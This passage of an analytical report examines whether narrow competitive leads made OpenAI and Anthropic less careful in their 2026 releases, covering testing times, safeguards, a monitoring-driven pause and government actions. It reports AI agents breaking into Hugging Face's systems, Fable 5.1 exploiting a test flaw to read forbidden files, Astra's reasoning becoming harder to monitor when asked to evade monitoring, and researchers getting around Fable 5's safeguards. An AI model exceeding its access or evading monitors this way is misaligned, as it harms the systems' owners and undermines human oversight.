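Close competition is a more plausible explanation for the decision if OpenAI was comparing itself with Mythos Preview than if it was looking only at public models. Among public models, OpenAI was already 2.6 points ahead of Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 Pro increased that lead to 5.8, so a few more days of testing posed little risk to its position. Against Mythos Preview, OpenAI was about 2.5 points behind before the launch and roughly level after it. Mythos Preview's lead in hacking, the area in which AISI needed more time, was much larger.

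In early June, by contrast, Anthropic's best public model was four points behind OpenAI's, and Fable 5 would narrowly put Anthropic in front. Even so, when Fable 5 launched, selected organisations had already been using a model of the same class for about two months. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

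DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic warned Fable 5's added precautions were imperfect and could get in the way of legitimate work. A developer trying to win back customers quickly would have reason to avoid such safeguards. So in the spring of 2026, the company that trailed in public was the more cautious of the two.

Anthropic may not have felt like a follower, though. It had known since at least April that it had a model about as good as OpenAI's best, which would have made the public gap less worrying.

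### The August lull

Between June 9 and September 1, 2026, no public model beat Fable 5's score of 162.5. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a record of about 165 by late August, so the frontier was roughly two months behind its usual pace. The top four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, were within a point and a half of one another. Any of the models the two companies were holding back could probably have taken first place.

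OpenAI had two reasons to slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved its security. On August 6, it concluded from new tests that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

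On August 18, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It also described a new monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of spotting dangerous activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, but on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

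The August lull is hard to see in the release dates. OpenAI went 56 days between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, compared with 77 between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic went 39 days between Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, compared with 70 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Outsiders know that August was different mainly because OpenAI announced its pauses. Labs may have paused at other times without telling anyone, which would make them look less careful in the public record than they were.

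Alibaba, Meta, xAI, Google and DeepSeek all continued to release new models in the first half of August. The best of these, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, more than five points below the top score, so none was likely to pass OpenAI during a short delay. Anthropic was the serious threat. It had released Opus 5 two weeks before OpenAI's announcement and, as its later figures showed, already had a stronger model internally.

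Commentators at the time disagreed about the motive. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but added that the labs had no formal agreement to hold back. Siegler also gave less flattering explanations, that the labs might have wanted to shut out competitors, cut spending before going public, or save scarce computing power.

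OpenAI's account is more specific than these alternatives. The company named the work it had stopped, the conditions for restarting it and the date the largest run resumed. It also said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company short of chips could have delayed a launch without announcing that its model might be dangerous and without adding monitoring that uses even more computing power.

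OpenAI may not have paused entirely by choice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. But the framework is OpenAI's own, and the company followed it even though that meant slowing down while 0.8 points behind its closest rival.

### Two launches in three days

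Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, ending the lull, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3. These two releases are the best pair for comparing a leader with a follower, because both companies faced the same news, the same customers and similar worries about hacking. They also competed openly on price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that Fable 5.1 costs 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work, and Willison notes that OpenAI charged the same base rates for Astra as Anthropic did for Fable.

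Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and came out on launch day. It includes findings that a company worried about its image might have left out. The model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on an automated test of misaligned behaviour. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because its models had recently misbehaved during hacking tests.

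According to the card, Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026, so Anthropic had the finished model for at most three months before launch. Part of those three months must have gone to training, so the testing time could be much shorter. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months between training and launch. The difference fits the general decline in testing time.

OpenAI was still testing Astra's safeguards on September 1, when *Path to Astra* described an ongoing new wave of attempts to break them. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to say when Astra would come out, but OpenAI released it two days later.

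Pressure from Fable 5.1 is probably not why Apollo had only three days for its test. To have three days before OpenAI's September 3 launch, Apollo must have started by August 31, the day before Fable 5.1 came out. Fable 5.1's launch therefore can't explain why the test began so late, though OpenAI could still have cut short a longer test or known Anthropic's plans in advance.

OpenAI was careful in other ways. It limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and warned everyone else that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. According to Fortune (2026), this arrangement also has a commercial side, because OpenAI sees sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue. But stopping paying customers' tasks by mistake is a real disadvantage when rivals are close.

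OpenAI also launched Astra despite its own finding that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, at least when testers ask the model to evade monitoring. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI says it won't accept further decline without new ways to check the model's alignment. Anthropic found weak evidence of the same problem in Fable 5.1 and released that model too.

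Astra's release therefore looks careful by some measures and hasty by others. OpenAI spent weeks on safeguards and internal security, then left outsiders little time to examine the result. GPT-5.5 followed a similar pattern. One plausible reason is that outside testing comes last, when the model is nearly finished, so a rushed schedule cuts into it first. If so, close competition could shorten outside testing even at a company that is otherwise becoming more careful.

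### Which predictions fit?

The evidence is mixed on the prediction that a small gap makes both labs less careful. GPT-4's long tests and Astra's short ones support it. The August pause is the strongest evidence against it, because OpenAI slowed down when it had a close rival and a model that could have taken first place. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also count against it, since Anthropic accepted extra safeguards and limits on access when small improvements decided who led. OpenAI skipped an outside check on GPT-5.5, which fits the prediction only if OpenAI was comparing the model with Mythos Preview, because it led public models by several points.

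The prediction fits the evidence better if it applies only to outside testing. The length of that testing is known for only two models in the table, GPT-4 and Astra, and the one with the larger lead was tested for far longer. But the two figures cover different kinds of tester and different years, so we can't separate the effect of the lead from the general fall in testing time.

Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are the main evidence against the prediction that falling behind makes a lab less careful. Anthropic's public models trailed by about four points before each, and it handled both more cautiously than OpenAI had handled GPT-5.5. The August pause is weaker evidence against the prediction, because OpenAI was behind by less than the index can reliably measure. Apollo had three days to test Astra, which is consistent with the prediction. But the table doesn't show how long outside testers had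 with Fable 5.1, so we can't tell whether Anthropic, then the leader, gave them more time.

Access rules offer some evidence that labs copy one another. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview's hacking abilities to selected organisations in April, and OpenAI did something similar with Astra in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the industry could follow the example of Fable 5.1's launch, which paired a better model with lower costs and new safeguards.

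OpenAI didn't copy Anthropic's restraint when it released GPT-5.5 to the public later in April. The February launches can't show whether the companies copied each other's level of caution, because neither could see the other's safety record before its own launch. To tell whether OpenAI copied Google with GPT-5.2, we would need to know how long Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and whether OpenAI changed its plans in response. Even the similar restrictions on Mythos Preview and Astra may have a simpler cause than copying. A company that has just rated its model Critical for hacking has reason to restrict it whether or not a rival did so first.

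## What else could explain how carefully labs release?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, only a small group of approved customers could use it. The US government had asked for this restriction, and OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the default, so the staged release may not reflect OpenAI's own caution. A lot besides the capability gap between labs changed between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, and some of it could have shortened tests or tightened safeguards even if no rival had come close.

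### Smaller steps and faster tests

A developer can reuse much of what it learned from testing its last model if the new one is only slightly better, so the length of testing should depend on the size of the improvement. Releases became smaller and more frequent, and some changed the underlying model very little. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, had almost the same pre-training loss as Fable 5.

This probably explains only part of the fall in testing time. A lab that releases a top model every ten weeks and gives evaluators a week with each allows about five weeks of testing a year, whereas GPT-4 alone had six months. To match that, the lab would have to allow five weeks per model. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4's six months included work by OpenAI's own testers. Astra's short testing time is harder to explain this way. It was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for hacking,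 so it should have had one of the longest outside tests of the year, but Apollo Research had three days to test it.

Automation would also reduce the number of days spent on testing without reducing the amount of testing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI spent 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's defences. With 10,000 chips, that would take about three days. OpenAI also planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the wider launch, and adding chips couldn't have shortened those two weeks.

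The best tests have become more expensive, and outsiders have little power to demand time for them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that test periods are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". If Chan is right, outside tests will be short whether the developer is far ahead of its rivals or level with them. That would explain why known outside tests have stayed short since spring 2025 even though the gap between the top two labs has changed.

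### More dangerous models

A more dangerous model should make any developer more careful, whether that developer is ahead or behind, and the extra care should target whatever makes the model dangerous. Anthropic's preparations for Fable 5 fit this pattern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on safeguards against hacking. It also set its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests, to refuse many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company required 30-day retention of Fable customers' data so that it could investigate attacks, and that this hurt it with customers. Anthropic took these steps while its public models were at least four points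 behind OpenAI's.

Commercial pressure could also have hurried the release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in less than three months, Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The extra staff make it more credible that the safeguards really improved, but a company rushing to launch would also assign more people to the last obstacle.

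The danger a model poses also explains OpenAI's August pause. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the pause as possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. But that danger doesn't explain why Apollo then had so little time with the model.

Models became more dangerous over the same years that leads narrowed. If close competition made labs less careful and the greater danger made them more careful, the two effects could cancel out. So finding no clear link between leads and caution wouldn't prove that competition has no effect.

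### Government action in 2026

Most of the important US government actions on releases came in a few months of 2026.

| Date | Action | Effect on releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | CAISI can evaluate their models before release |
| June 2 | Executive Order 14409 | Developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access |
| June 12 | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdraws both models until July 1 |
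| Late June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Approved customers only, until early July |
| August 4 | Voluntary review framework | Terms not public |
| September 29 | White House accord | Audits, with no limit on speed |

The May agreements also let developers supply model versions with reduced safeguards for testing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

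The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they release it to "other trusted partners". This is weaker than a 30-day waiting period because 30 days is the maximum, and the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking ability. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

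The government originally considered a longer review, of 90 days, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The summary also reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness. Fear about the country's competitive position, rather than a particular lab's, may therefore have shortened a safety review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short to find the risks.

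On Friday, June 12, ten days after the order, the government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

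Anthropic says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it isn't the only critic of the controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision to impose them arbitrary because no formal test or agreed threshold supported it.

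Later that month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CAISI tested the model, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and the administration then lifted the restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on July 9.

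Neither restriction shows how a lab responds to a close rival, so a comparison of caution with the size of a lead should exclude both. They may also have reduced the pressure to release quickly for a while, because a delay hurts a lab less if its main competitor has to wait too.

Government attention can also make leaders look more careful than followers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the administration agreed a review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, but kept its terms private. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. The framework doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A Chinese follower such as Moonshot can therefore publish a model without the review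 that its American rivals may go through, regardless of how far behind it is. The secrecy is also a problem because government agencies may have had access to Astra for longer than Apollo did.

State laws affect what labs disclose more than how long they test models. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a minimum testing period. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and normally to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

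In 2025, some developers published model cards late. SB 53 gives developers a reason to publish on time, however close their rivals are. But it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used fewer. The company published long system cards anyway, so the law can't be the whole reason for prompt disclosure. None of these measures can explain why testing time fell between 2023 and 2025.

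### The White House accord

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent outside auditor, and has an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop new models.

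*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

If the accord matters, outside auditing should spread to all the signatories, whether they are ahead or behind, while releases continue at the same pace. Anthropic and OpenAI brought evaluators inside within two months. But Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that both had promised employee-level access earlier in September, so the accord wasn't what first prompted them. Both also launched new top models within seven weeks of signing, which fits Gan's prediction that audits alone won't slow the race. A better test will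 be whether Google, Meta and xAI also let auditors in, because that will show whether the accord changes anything at companies that weren't already planning to do so.

### Customers, investors and staff

Labs can change their access rules to keep customers, for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage, because it worried about computing capacity. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol made this plan untenable, and from July 20 Anthropic included the model in its more expensive plans. Close competition widened access in this case, but Anthropic had already released the model, so the change didn't reduce safety testing. Willison also wondered whether Anthropic would have to reduce its training to serve the extra customers, in which case close competition would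 have slowed development.

Investors put pressure on labs even when no rival is close. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large needs revenue from new models whether it is first or third. But investors also lose money if a model causes a disaster. Basu reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its share sale, and that OpenAI delayed its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

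Staff mostly push for caution, but executives don't always listen. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the labs were "gambling with our lives". Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The hacking took place between May and July, so the warnings probably came while OpenAI ranked first on the ECI. If so, the company dismissed them despite being ahead.

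Public opinion should affect all the labs at once. A sudden increase in caution after the summer's break-ins could be a response to public alarm as easily as to the danger itself, and we can't tell which from the releases alone.

Developers also differ in culture. If culture explains how carefully they release, those differences in care should last even when their positions in the race change. Anthropic fits this pattern fairly well in 2026. It added safeguards and kept a less restricted version for selected users both when it trailed in June and when it led in September. OpenAI fits less well, since it released GPT-5.5 before AISI could check the final safeguards, then held back Astra four months later. A stable culture can't explain that change, but the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability could.

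### Does less testing narrow the gap?

Short testing could also make a lead look narrow, because a follower that tests less releases sooner. Suppose a follower finishes training each model four months after the leader finishes an equally good one. If both test for three months, their releases are four months apart, but if the follower tests for only one month, the gap shrinks to two. An outsider who saw the narrow gap and the short test might conclude that the narrow lead had caused the short test.

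A follower that cuts its testing can release sooner and narrow the gap. This could have mattered when tests took months, but it matters less if a developer can save only a few weeks, since three weeks of progress at 15 points a year is less than one ECI point. A leader that cuts its testing increases its lead, so in that case less testing goes with a larger lead.

Caution can also change the gap. Because Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, its best public model was 5.8 points behind OpenAI's in late April and still four points behind in early June. OpenAI's pause in August kept the top labs close together when Astra could probably have taken first place. Researchers should therefore compare a lab's caution with the gap on the day of its decision, not the gap that followed.

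### Two trends that fall together

Narrow leads and short tests could be strongly correlated even if neither caused the other. The invented example below has two releases each year. Leads shrink because investors fund more competitors, and tests get shorter because software does more of the work. Labs ignore their leads when they decide how long to test.

| Year | Release with the wider lead | Release with the narrower lead |
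|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12-month lead, 20 weeks of tests | 10-month lead, 22 weeks of tests |
| 2 | 9-month lead, 16 weeks of tests | 7-month lead, 14 weeks of tests |
| 3 | 6-month lead, 10 weeks of tests | 4-month lead, 8 weeks of tests |
| 4 | 3-month lead, 4 weeks of tests | 1-month lead, 6 weeks of tests |

Across all eight releases, the correlation between lead and testing time is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But releases from the same year show no consistent relationship. The release with the wider lead got two weeks more testing in years 2 and 3 and two weeks less in years 1 and 4, so the average difference is zero.

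The comparison between GPT-4 and Astra has the same weakness, which releases a few days or weeks apart mostly avoid.

However, comparing only releases from the same period could leave out part of competition's effect, because it removes the trend over time. Labs may have automated their tests and released models more often because rivals were catching up. If OpenAI automated its tests to match a faster pace set by competition, then automation is one of the ways competition shortened tests.
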